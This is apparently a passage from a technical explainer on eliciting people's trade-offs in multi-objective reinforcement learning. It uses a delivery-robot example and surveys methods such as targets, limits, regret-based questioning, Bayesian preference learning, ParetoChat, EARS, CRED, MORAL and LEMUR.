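C's largest shortfall is smaller than any other policy's, so the method chooses C, which no weighted sum would do. The full formula is nearly the same as the training score in IPRO, but it uses the operator's targets instead of the algorithm's minimums. If some policies beat every target, the method looks for the one that beats them by the widest margin. After seeing C, the operator can change the targets and run the method again.

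Asking for targets still involves weights, because the ranges act as hidden ones. If the team sets the worst case at 30 near misses, B's shortfall shrinks from 2/9 to 2/29, or 0.07, and B wins. The result is also sensitive to the target itself. If the operator hopes for 41 deliveries instead of 40, C's shortfall rises to 0.25 and B wins again. People often choose round numbers for targets, so the team should try neighbouring values before relying on the result.

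The way people enter their ideals can also affect what they state. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment on the US federal budget with over 2,000 paid workers. The design of the interface distorted both people's ideal budgets and their statements about how much they cared about each item. In the paper's alternative method, each person improves the current budget within a small permitted range, the next person starts from the result, and the range shrinks over time. Of three versions, only the one that capped the change to each item separately settled consistently on a single budget. A robot's operators could likewise say which way to move from the current policy, although the robot's five policies leave few small moves to choose from.

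### Limits and the exchange rates they imply

Unlike a target, a limit rules out any policy that breaks it. No policy or mixture of policies makes at least 40 deliveries with at most 3 near misses. If these numbers are targets, they lead to C, but if they are limits, no policy is acceptable. An interviewer therefore has to find out whether each number is a target or a limit.

Even a limit that people set without thinking about trade-offs implies an exchange rate. Suppose the permit allows an average of three near misses a day. The robot can then deliver at most 38 parcels a day on average, by alternating B and D. If the town allowed four, the robot could run B on three days out of four and average 42, so the extra near miss is worth 4 deliveries. This rate holds for any limit between one and five. Between five and ten it is 0.8, and above ten the limit has no effect because A already satisfies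 it.

Training can find this rate without knowing the front. The agent maximises

deliveries − λ × (near misses − 3)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts after each round. If the policy averages more than three near misses, λ goes up, and if it averages fewer, λ goes down. Suppose λ starts at 1.5 and changes each time by half the difference from the limit. Training gives B, with five near misses, so λ rises to 2.5, then to 3.5 and 4.5. At 4.5 the best policy is D, with one near miss, so λ falls back to 3.5 and training gives B again. From then on λ jumps back and forth across 4, and the two policies average three near misses and 38 deliveries. A team that keeps only the last policy gets either B, which breaks the limit, or D, which makes eight fewer deliveries than the mixture.

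Showing the operator the multiplier can help them choose a better limit. Someone who chose a limit of three because it sounded reasonable, but would give up only two deliveries to avoid a near miss, would be happier with a limit of five. Someone who would give up six would be happier with a limit of one. If the law sets the limit, though, the multiplier still measures the deliveries lost per near miss avoided, but it can't be used to infer the operator's preferences.

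A limit that applies to every single day has no such exchange rate, because the robot can't make up for a bad day with a good one. With a daily limit of three near misses, the best policy is C, which no fixed exchange rate selects. The team therefore has to train with the limit itself or let the robot count its near misses.

### Steering the search in conversation

Few people get their targets or limits right before they have seen any results. Interactive methods therefore alternate between showing the person a solution and asking for a reaction. In NIMBUS, for example, the person marks each objective in the current solution as one to improve, keep or allow to get worse. Such methods still require structured answers. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) proposes using a language model to translate plain-language requests into weights, an order of priority, targets or limits. The system passes these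 to ordinary optimisation software, then explains the solution and the settings that produced it.

In an example with invented data, a user asked for a balance between cost and delivery time. ParetoChat used equal weights and found a plan that cost €9,000 and took 36 minutes. When the user asked for about 30 minutes, ParetoChat set a target and found a plan that cost €25,000 and took 34 minutes. The user objected to the cost and asked for something in between, so ParetoChat searched only between those two solutions and offered a plan that cost €14,000 and took 35 minutes. The user never had to give a weight, but did have to recognise a good trade-off when shown one.

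Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and a reference-point method on standard optimisation problems with two to four objectives. An AI agent played the decision maker. It didn't know its utility function, but a tool gave it the exact utility of every solution it looked at. The agent looked at only about six solutions per session with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with the other methods. ParetoChat was competitive on some problems when the hidden utility was a weighted sum, but it did worst on all four types of problem when the utility was curved. With three objectives, its final choice fell short of the best by 3.3% of the difference between the best and worst solutions on the front, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method. Longer sessions helped, and in the three-objective test with a weighted sum, asking the agent for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found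 the best solution from 1 to 9 out of 30.

No person took part in this comparison. A real operator has no tool that scores each policy exactly, and may get tired, change their mind or stick close to the first solution they see. Sun and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Buchanan and Corner, in which people used two interactive methods on a production schedule. The method with a fixed starting point significantly influenced their final choice, but the method that allowed free exploration did not. A single language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote both sides of Ceyhan's conversations, which may have made the requests easier to interpret than a stranger's would be.

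Ceyhan also used ParetoChat on past data from the company's own dispatch system, including a case with 449 orders and 284 couriers, and there it misread a request. When the user told it to minimise delivery delay, it gave that objective 80% of the weight and reached a total of 288 minutes. When asked for the minimum it could achieve, it repeated the same weights and result. After a third request, it raised the weight to 90% and the delay fell to 285 minutes. ParetoChat applied a strict order of priority only when the user named that method. The delay stayed at 285 minutes, and pickup delays rose from 4 minutes to 10, possibly because the dispatch software doesn't guarantee the best solution. The user could spot the misreading because ParetoChat displays its settings.

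The dispatch software needs only a new calculation for each request, whereas a robot may need a new training run. Such a conversation is more practical if the team has already trained a set of policies, or a single network that accepts any weights. The language model then only has to select among behaviours the robot has learned, and the operator doesn't have to wait for training.

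## Asking people to compare outcomes

An operator may know which of two working days they prefer even if they can't say how many deliveries would make up for a near miss. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learn a reward function from such choices in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They explain that people struggle to assign a number to an action or a whole run, and often can't demonstrate what they want either, for instance with a robot arm that has many joints. Comparisons are easiest to interpret when the objectives are settled and the operator's utility is a weighted sum of them, with only the weights unknown.

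### What one answer rules out

An operator can identify the best of the robot's policies by choosing between B and D and then, if necessary, between A and B. Each choice gives an inequality for k. B makes 16 more deliveries than D but has 4 more near misses, so an operator who prefers B must have a k that satisfies 16 − 4k > 0, which means k is below 4. In the same way, the choice between A and B shows whether k is above or below 0.8.

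Now suppose the operator also cares about noise, and would give up c deliveries to avoid one complaint. If B causes 2 more complaints than D, preferring B to D means 16 − 4k − 2c > 0. On a graph with k on one axis and c on the other, the pairs that satisfy this lie on one side of a straight line, and the answer rules out those on the other side. With more objectives, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is called a half-space. After several answers, the weights that remain possible fill a region with flat sides.

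### Choosing while k is still uncertain

The team may have to pick a policy before it knows k exactly. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, propose choosing the one with the smallest worst-case regret. A policy's regret at a given k is how far its utility falls short of the best policy's. If k lies somewhere between 2 and 5, the robot's policies compare as follows:

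| Policy | Regret at k = 2 | Regret at k = 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 4 | **4** |
| C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because between them a policy's regret never exceeds the higher of its two end values. B is the safest choice. Whatever k is, no other policy can beat it by more than four deliveries a day. Regan and Boutilier also allow random policies, which can do better. Running B on two days out of three and D on the third lowers the worst-case regret to 2.7 deliveries a day.

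An older rule, maximin, picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility. For the robot, that policy is D, which scores 25 at k = 5. At k = 2, however, D's utility is eight deliveries' worth lower than B's. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative because it judges every policy by the most pessimistic reward, even where no policy could do well. One can also assign probabilities to the values of k and maximise the average utility, but this gives no limit on the loss.

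Regret is also useful for choosing the next question. Regan and Boutilier ask whether a reward is at least some number b, which needs only a yes or no. The midpoint of the robot's range is 3.5, but if the operator answered "yes" to "Is k at least 3.5?", the range would still be 3.5 to 5, and the best choice, D, would have a worst-case regret of 2. Asking whether k is at least 4 removes all regret, whichever way the operator answers. If the company doesn't mind losing up to four deliveries a day, it can run B without asking anything.

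Their questions concern the reward for a single action in a single state. They acknowledge that people may call a state bad because of what it leads to, which the reward for later states already covers. Comparing whole days avoids this problem.

### Cutting the region in half

A team that plans to use the robot in several towns needs k itself, since each town has its own Pareto front and its own thresholds. Shi and Knox end their design procedure with a method for narrowing down the weights:

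1. Find the centre of the region that the answers so far allow.
2. Invent two outcomes that a person with exactly those weights would find equally good.
3. Ask which is better, and discard the part of the region that contradicts the answer.
4. Repeat until the region is small enough.

With a single exchange rate, the centre is the midpoint. If k starts out between 0 and 10, the first question tests k = 5, the next tests 2.5 or 7.5, and seven answers narrow k to a range less than 0.1 wide. With more weights, the centre can be defined in more than one way. The analytic centre is the point with the largest product of distances to the region's sides. Shi and Knox expect it to be good enough for the small number of objectives in a typical reward. If questions are very hard to get answers to, they recommend the volumetric centre, which removes more of the region per answer.

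Both versions need on the order of n log κ questions, where n is the number of weights and κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the error the team will accept. For a region 100 times the acceptable error, n log κ is about 11 for two weights and 69 for ten, though the actual number of questions also depends on a constant that the formula leaves out. Increasing the precision has a smaller effect, since making the acceptable error ten times smaller adds 23 to the figure for ten weights.

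An interviewer who invents the outcomes can put the cut exactly where they want it. To test k = 3.5, they could offer a choice between 44 deliveries with 5 near misses and 30 deliveries with 1. Shi and Knox suggest rounding such numbers to make them easier to read, or moving both outcomes towards more familiar values. Moving both by the same amount leaves the cut at 3.5, but rounding 44 up to 45 shifts it to 3.75.

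The method makes no allowance for wrong answers. Suppose the operator's true exchange rate is 3, but they misread the first question and their answer implies that k is above 5. Every later question tests a value between 5 and 10, and the operator correctly answers each time that k is lower. The range closes in on 5, so training produces D, which at k = 3 is worth four deliveries a day less than B. The answers can never conflict, because no question covers values that have already been ruled out. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but a conflict would alert an interviewer to the mistake. Without one, the only clue is that every answer after the first points to the same edge of the range.

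### Allowing for mistakes

Bayesian methods keep every weight in play and change only how probable each one is. To do this they need a model of how people make mistakes. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option rises smoothly with its lead in utility:

chance of choosing B over D = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/s))

The lead is B's utility minus D's, and s determines how erratic the operator's answers are. With s = 4, the operator picks the better option 73% of the time when it leads by four deliveries and 95% when it leads by twelve.

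Suppose k is 1, 3 or 5, with equal probability, and the operator chooses B over D:

| k | Probability before | B's lead | Chance of choosing B | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 12 | 95% | 49% |
| 3 | 33% | 4 | 73% | 37% |
| 5 | 33% | −4 | 27% | 14% |

The last column multiplies the probability before the choice by the chance of choosing B, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A cutting plane would have ruled out k = 5. Here k = 5 keeps a 14% chance, and if the operator later faces a similar trade and picks D, that chance rises back to 45%, the same as for k = 3.

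The result depends heavily on s, which the team has to guess or estimate. With s = 1, the same answer would have put the probability of k = 5 below 1%. Repeating a question also gives less evidence than the formula assumes, because people remember their first answer.

Sadigh and colleagues choose each question to remove as much of the remaining volume of possible reward weights as possible, counting more likely weights more heavily. They prove a bound on the number of questions needed. In simulated driving, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate the runs to compare. They also tested it with real people.

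Later work often chooses questions that maximise information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. An error-free answer to a question with two equally likely answers gives one bit. With the three values of k above, "B or D?" gives 0.28 bits and "A or B?" gives 0.20. "B or E?" gives only 0.01, because B dominates E and people should choose it whatever their k.

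Offering more than two options can also get more information from each answer. In *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025) help developers decide how much of a model's accuracy to give up to protect the privacy of people in its training data. They show a hypothetical curve of trade-offs and ask for the best point on it. For the robot, the curve might set deliveries at 16 times the square root of near misses. An operator who picks 32 deliveries with 4 near misses has k = 4, because the curve's slope at that point is 4 deliveries per near miss. On six datasets, this approach needed fewer interactions than the alternatives, including pairwise comparisons.

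### Preferences that no weight fits

An operator with a daily cap of three near misses prefers C to both B and D, which no value of k allows. Cutting planes would rule out all weights. The Bayesian update above would treat the answers as noise and assign a probability of 38% each to k = 3 and k = 5, although neither value makes C the best policy.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a more flexible model, the Gaussian process, to learn nonlinear rewards from comparisons. The model estimates the utility of every return vector, with a margin of uncertainty, and assumes that similar return vectors have similar utilities. Each answer adjusts the estimates around the two options and narrows the uncertainty there. The model can learn that utility peaks at C, but it learns less from each answer than a weighted sum does,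 because a choice between B and D reveals little about outcomes far from both.

Zintgraf and colleagues recover some of that loss by using the fact that more of each objective is better. They add comparisons that the user never sees, in which an ideal outcome (50 deliveries with 1 near miss, for the robot) beats every option and the worst combination (30 with 10) loses to them all. They also start by assuming that all objectives matter equally, but drop this assumption after five questions because it begins to hinder the search. For each new comparison, they choose the option expected to improve most on the current favourite, so an uncertain option can be worth showing even if its estimate is no higher than the favourite's.

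One study compared three ways of asking. Users could choose between the current favourite and a new option, insert the new option into a ranking of everything seen so far, or sort the options into groups. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking and grouping led to better options than pairwise choices did, especially when the answers were noisy.

The difference disappeared with real people. Fifty online workers chose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home, acting out the preferences of a person described to them. In the one minute they had for each method, they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions. All three methods found similarly good jobs. Most workers felt that the system understood them, especially with pairwise questions, but more of them wanted ranking in a real tool than either other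 method. The fewest wanted grouping, which surprised the researchers.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the system on a real problem. It involved 11 objectives, covering delays and queues in one of the city's busiest areas, and 75 signal settings that no other setting dominated. The experts could stop whenever they were satisfied:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
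| Time on pairwise questions | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time on ranking questions | 1:43 | 6:14 |

Each expert spent longer on whichever method they used first, so the times do not show which is quicker. Both preferred ranking. They also picked the same setting when ranking and different settings when choosing between pairs, but with only two people this could easily be chance.

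### Comparing whole policies

A policy with random results is hard to judge from a single run. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of one policy that produces good and bad runs at random and another that always produces mediocre ones. Comparing one run from each does not reveal which policy a person prefers, so they ask people to compare the policies themselves. They accept "indistinguishable" as an answer when the two policies differ in value by no more than a small amount ε.

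A choice between two policies says which is better but not by how much. To measure the difference, Shao and colleagues mix one of them with a policy of doing nothing, which scores zero on every objective. For a robot operator with k = 3, the questions could run as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| A every day, or D every day? | D |
| A every day, or D on half the days and the depot on the rest? | A |
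| A every day, or D on three days out of four and the depot on the rest? | indistinguishable |

The last answer means that 50 − 10k is about three quarters of 30 − k, which gives k = 2.97. With more objectives, the algorithm adds policies whose return vectors point in new directions, finds a share for each by the same kind of search, and solves the resulting equations together. People should highly value the policy they compare with all the others, because if it were worth almost nothing to them, adding idle days would make no noticeable difference.

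For m objectives, the number of questions is of order m log(m/ε). The final policy loses utility of at most order m^(13/6) × ε^(1/3) if the team sets one parameter of the algorithm well. Because of the cube root, halving this bound requires people to notice differences one eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this. Their proof also assumes that the agent's environment is known, that no objective has negative rewards (near misses in the robot example do), and that people never choose wrongly when the difference exceeds ε. Idle days may also bother the operator for reasons that neither count covers, such as a shop's promise of same-day delivery to its customers.

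To make policies easier to picture, Shao and colleagues replace each one with at most m + 1 of its own runs, weighted so that their average exactly equals the policy's. A random sample of runs could miss a rare crash, leaving people who care only about crashes with no basis for comparing policies. In the paper's example, a road route to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so under the paper's model someone who cares only about time would choose it. But most people with a flight to catch would take the subway. Showing people the spread of outcomes encourages them to respond to risk, and anyone fitting a model of average returns to their choices would mistake that response for a dislike of something else about the road.

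### Questions and answers from language models

So far the team has had to supply the objectives and the policies. EARS, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe, and needs no trained policies or simulator runs. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, discard whatever the agent can't observe, and write the rest as short programs that compute reward features. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach in an episode.

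EARS then makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its estimated range. For a pandemic, one might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown. EARS generates many candidate pairs and has people compare the pair whose ranking varies most across the remaining weights. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, on the untested assumption that this makes them easier to compare. One version of EARS assumes that every answer is right and looks for pairs that some of the remaining weights would rank one way and some the other. The other version assumes Bradley-Terry noise and measures the disagreement among ten small neural networks. In both versions, the final reward is a weighted sum.

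Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to people with diabetes and controlling automated cars on a motorway. Each task had two hidden reward formulas that stood in for what people want. They scored each learned reward with the trajectory alignment coefficient, a rank correlation between its ordering of 500 real trajectories and the hidden formula's ordering. A negative score means the two orderings tend to be opposite.

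The competing approach was to have a language model write the whole reward. In the following comparison, both methods received a very detailed description of the formula, and in EARS a language model used that description to answer the comparison questions:

| Task | Language model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, formula 1 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, formula 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
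| Insulin, formula 1 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, formula 2 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, formula 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, formula 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These are averages of three runs, and the differences in the two traffic rows are within the margin of error. The detailed descriptions even included how much one objective was worth in terms of another. For the second pandemic formula, one more percentage point of the population in critical condition was described as being as bad as the strictest lockdown. The language model that wrote the whole reward still scored only 0.58.

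With a vaguer description, like one a careful official might write, EARS raised the score for the first insulin formula from 0.27 to 0.85. But on the first traffic formula, which balances speed against safe distances, EARS scored −0.03, no better than a random ordering, while the language model that wrote the reward directly scored 0.27.

Another test used the hidden formula to answer the questions. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic formulas and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin ones. The language model did better on the second insulin formula when it had a description, scoring 0.79 with the vague one and 0.84 with the detailed one. EARS needed no more answers than two methods that learned from real trajectories, and far fewer than one of them. When EARS made up trajectories from the raw observations instead of its features, its insulin scores fell to 0.44 and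 0.07.

A formula or a language model, rather than a person, answered all of these questions. The formula could not judge made-up trajectories directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which may have made the results look better than they should. They also scaled the noise so that the better trajectory would be chosen about 90% of the time, but a tired or undecided person could be much less consistent. The experiments are good evidence that comparisons can recover a trade-off that a language model fails to write down, even when the same kind of model answers the questions, but they did not test whether people can answer them.

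### Imagining the surroundings

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested its questions on people. Its method keeps a probability for every set of weights, like the Bayesian update above, but uses those weights to generate the trajectories it asks about. It samples some sets of weights that differ widely, finds the robot's best trajectory for each, and asks people to compare the pair with the highest information gain.

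If CRED sampled k = 1 and k = 3 for the delivery robot, both would lead to B and there would be nothing to compare. CRED therefore also changes the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, to find one where the competing weights lead to different behaviour. This is worthwhile only if the robot will later work somewhere with different thresholds.

Twenty-five people from a university campus used CRED and two simpler methods on two tasks, with six questions per task for each method. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table. In the other, a delivery robot chose a route through a street network. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics or avoiding asphalt roads, so they could compare the learned reward with a known one. The median correlations were:

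| Method | Table | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the current average estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All the differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant except that between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also found CRED's questions easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random trajectories and 5 for the remaining method. In simulations of the street task, random trajectories had been competitive with CRED. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they were more varied and therefore more informative to a simulated user, but real people found them harder to interpret.

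### Outcomes that cannot happen

The methods differ in how realistic the outcomes they show people must be. EARS samples each feature separately, so it may describe overflowing hospitals when hardly anyone is ill. CRED generates imaginary environments, but the robot's behaviour in them is possible. Shao and colleagues use only runs that the policy could produce, and explicitly exclude journeys that jump from Manhattan traffic to a street in New Orleans. Zintgraf and colleagues are the strictest, offering only options from the computed front. They argue that unattainable options waste the user's time and may bias the answers or raise false hopes.

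The robot's operator might well be disappointed by B's 46 deliveries and 5 near misses after considering an imaginary day with 50 deliveries and 1 near miss. If the imaginary result seems impossible, they may also suspect that the robot had an unusually quiet day and discount the result. Their answer then depends on that guess as well as on their exchange rate.

Imagined outcomes let people judge dangers without anyone experiencing them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) tests ReQueST, a method that learns from people's judgements of invented behaviour. In a navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. The comparison methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

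Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could never occur, and propose a study with experts to find out. Until someone does that study, a team can start with real policies, which often suffice. The six pairs of policies A, B, C and D test k at 0.8, 2, 2.2, 3, 4 and 5. The team would need invented outcomes only to test values in between, and those tests wouldn't change which of these policies is best.

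### How many questions people will answer

The Amsterdam experts stopped after about 20 pairwise questions, which took them 8 to 11 seconds each. At that pace, the 1,000 to 2,000 answers that EARS took from its formulas would require two to six hours of uninterrupted work. Fatigue doesn't limit a language model, but the quality of its answers is limited by the description it is given, which someone has to write.

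In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning gave feedback on simulated robots for 21 minutes with each of two tools. One tool showed pairs of behaviours, and the other let them compare whole groups. They rated the pairwise tool as easier to use, but the group tool led to an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648, and produced the better policy in seven sessions out of ten. A team that picks the format people find easiest may therefore need more of those people's time to get an equally good policy.

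Ranking is a reasonable compromise for a short list of policies. If the operator ranks the robot's policies B, D, C, A, that single answer puts k between 3 and 4, because B beats D only if k is below 4 and D beats C only if k is above 3. Ranking also provides a check that comparing separate pairs does not. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, but a weighted sum of deliveries and near misses allows only seven of them. An operator who gives one of the other 17 has made a mistake, combines the objectives differently, or cares about something that is not on the list.

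## Learning the objectives themselves from comparisons

The methods so far require software that can measure each objective, or at least the features behind it, but some wishes can't be measured this way. For example, the town may want its robot to be considerate. Nobody can write code that scores consideration, so the team has to learn the reward itself from comparisons, which anyone can make by watching two clips of the robot and saying which they prefer. If these comparisons reflect several conflicting wishes, the reward should have several parts.

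### What a single reward model hides

The usual approach trains a neural network, called a reward model, to output a single reward for each state and action. The sum of these rewards over a clip is the clip's predicted utility. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley-Terry model, applied to these utilities, fits people's choices as closely as possible.

Suppose half the raters are shopkeepers who care only about deliveries, and half are parents who care only about near misses. Between A and D, the shopkeepers choose A and the parents choose D. The network fits this even split best by giving both days the same utility. It would learn the same thing if every rater had found the two days equally good and picked at random, so the designer cannot tell strong disagreement from indifference. A single rater can produce the same pattern by watching the parcels in one clip and the pedestrians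 in the next.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to an agent trained this way. Two scripted teachers, programs that answer according to a hidden formula, judged clips from four simulated tasks. In a task with a running robot, one teacher favored speed and the other favored a slow, efficient gait. An agent trained on the pooled answers made no progress on any of the tasks, and neither did one trained on the average of two separately learned rewards. The comparison was somewhat unfair to these two agents, because each method was scored on its best policy for each teacher, and they had only one policy each. But their flat learning curves are what one would expect when opposing preferences cancel out and leave little to learn from.

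### One reward for each group

An early solution was to keep the groups apart. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn one reward per group from demonstrations and then use comparisons to find the weights between them:

1. Each group demonstrates the task. For each group, the algorithm trains a policy that imitates the demonstrations, together with a second network that classifies each step as the policy's or the group's. To do this, the second network learns a score that is high for steps the group would take, and this score becomes the group's reward.
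2. The algorithm divides each reward by the return that the imitating policy earns on it, so that no group dominates merely because its numbers are larger.
3. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, starting from a wide range of possible weights and using their average.
4. From time to time, a person compares two of the agent's recent runs. A Bayesian update narrows the range of weights, and training continues with the new average.

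The result is one policy. Peschl and colleagues choose the questions by the same rule as Sadigh and colleagues.

Their first experiment used a small grid world with a fire and six lost people. The researchers wrote the firefighting reward themselves and learned the reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations. A program then answered the comparisons, always choosing the run that saved more people and, in a tie, the one that spent more time on the fire. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.08 for firefighting. After 1,000 answers, an agent with a single reward model saved nearly as many people, 5.62, but scored only 12.32 for firefighting.

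The contrast between 25 and 1,000 overstates MORAL's advantage, because MORAL also had the demonstrations and a finished reward for the fire. Peschl and colleagues suggest that the single model lost what it had learned about the fire while learning to save more people. The answers also provided little information about the fire, since it affected a choice only when both runs saved the same number of people.

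In a larger grid world, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and had to walk around vases. One group of demonstrations showed helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. With 25 answers per run, most of the resulting policies came close to the requested mix of the three jobs. The answers were never based on vases, and the agent broke more of them when the answers favoured deliveries, because the handwritten delivery reward did not penalise breaking them. When Peschl and colleagues removed that reward and had a program always choose the trajectory with more broken vases, breakages still fell during training, because both learned rewards penalised them and no mixture of the two could encourage them. The agent can therefore learn shared norms even from a hostile rater, but only if every reward in the mixture includes those norms. Ordinary mistakes did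 more harm, as replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones sharply increased the mismatch between the requested and the actual mix.

MORAL never updates its group rewards after the demonstrations. When Adikari and colleagues tested it on a simulated hopping robot, its returns peaked halfway through training and then declined. They attribute the decline to the agent reaching situations that the fixed rewards do not cover. Their method, LEMUR, replaces the demonstrations with comparisons. It trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers, keeps collecting comparisons as the agent improves, and rescores all stored experience whenever a reward changes. It produces six policies that weight the teachers differently, and the people concerned choose among them.

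LEMUR used 3,900 answers per teacher by default, though 260 were enough for adequate policies on the running robot. In a small human trial, members of the research team played the two teachers and each judged 200 pairs of videos in under 30 minutes. Training on the fast teacher's answers alone led to long, bounding strides, and training on the calm teacher's alone led to a low crouch. LEMUR found a gait that balanced the two. Because the raters knew the method, the trial is weak evidence of how members of the public would do.

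A reward learned from shopkeepers reflects everything the shopkeepers want, which may include some safety as well as deliveries. Weighting the groups therefore means deciding how much each group's overall view counts.

### Asking under a stated weighting

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate the objectives with a different kind of question. For the robot, it could be:

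*Suppose deliveries count for 70% and safety for 30%. Which of these two runs is better?*

The reward model outputs one number per objective at each step. To predict a choice, the algorithm adds up these numbers over each run, combines the totals using the stated weights, and puts the difference between the runs into the Bradley-Terry formula. Changing the weights between questions separates the objectives. When deliveries count for 100%, only the first output affects the prediction, so training fits that output to deliveries. The agent then trains on the learned rewards with the 2019 method of Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, which uses a single network for all weightings.

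Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect rater, who answers consistently for any two runs and any weighting, provides enough information to find every policy that some weighted sum selects. Questions that put all the weight on one objective can also help identify Pareto-optimal policies that no weighted sum selects. If an operator prefers B to C when only deliveries count, and C to B when only near misses count, then neither policy dominates the other. With enough such answers, a team could discover that C is on the Pareto front, although it would have to compare all the candidate policies with one another.

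In the experiments, a scripted teacher calculated the answers from the true rewards. Each round of feedback covered 300 pairs under 10 weightings, or 3,000 answers. A person working at the pace of the Amsterdam traffic experts would need about seven to nine hours for one round. Training on the learned rewards led to about the same average utility as training on the true ones on Deep Sea Treasure and on a task with six nutrients to balance, and to higher average utility on an energy storage task and a simulated motorway. The learned rewards may just have been easier to train on, since the teacher's answers could not contain more information about what people want than the true rewards they came from. On the motorway, the agent with the true reward got much worse after a good start and recovered slowly.

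Real raters, unlike the scripted teacher, would struggle to interpret a weighting such as "safety counts for 30%". It is as vague as "twice as important", and here an interviewer cannot clarify it by stating amounts, because nobody has measured the objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, raise a similar objection, that the rater has to quantify each objective before combining them. The extreme weightings avoid this problem, because anyone can answer "Looking only at the pedestrians, which run is better?" Once a team has learned the individual objectives, it can ask about the exchange rate between them separately.

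Raters whose preferences conflict should not share one such model. Adikari and colleagues gave it the pooled answers of both teachers, and on the hopping robot its policies had a hypervolume of 2.27 million, compared with 3.67 million for LEMUR. On the other three tasks, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Both designs require knowing either who is answering or which weighting applies. Choices without either are easier to collect but provide less information. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that raters weigh the objectives mentally, but their main identifiability result takes the return vectors as given, so it recovers only the weights.

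Drago and colleagues still ask the rater which of two runs is better, but they allow more answers. The rater can choose the first run, choose the second, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. The team has to decide in advance how many objectives there are, but nobody has to specify weights or judge each objective separately. The method, comparison-based reinforcement learning, assumes that the rater has a hidden utility for each objective and that "incomparable" means the objectives conflict.

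The extended Bradley-Terry model gives each of the four answers a score, and the probability of an answer is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four. S is the sum of the first run's leads over the second on all objectives, where a lead is negative if the first run is behind. The spread is the square root of the sum of squared differences between each lead and the average lead.

To try this on the robot, suppose that the operator's hidden utility rises by 1 for every two deliveries and falls by 1 for every near miss. B then leads E by 3 on deliveries and by 1 on safety, while A leads B by 2 on deliveries and trails by 5 on safety. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts:

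| Answer | Score | B or E? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is better | S/2 | 60% | 1% |
| The second is better | −S/2 | 1% | 23% |
| Equally good | α | 22% | 14% |
| Incomparable | γ × spread + β | 17% | 62% |

The parameters α and β describe how readily the operator answers "equally good" or "incomparable" in general, and γ describes how strongly conflict pushes them towards "incomparable". With a single objective the spread is always zero, and if the operator never gives either of these answers, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

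### Why training can get stuck

Training fits the utilities by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded answers. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference in utility. If the utility is also a weighted sum of known features, the loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent reaches the global minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that no suitable model of the four answers has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

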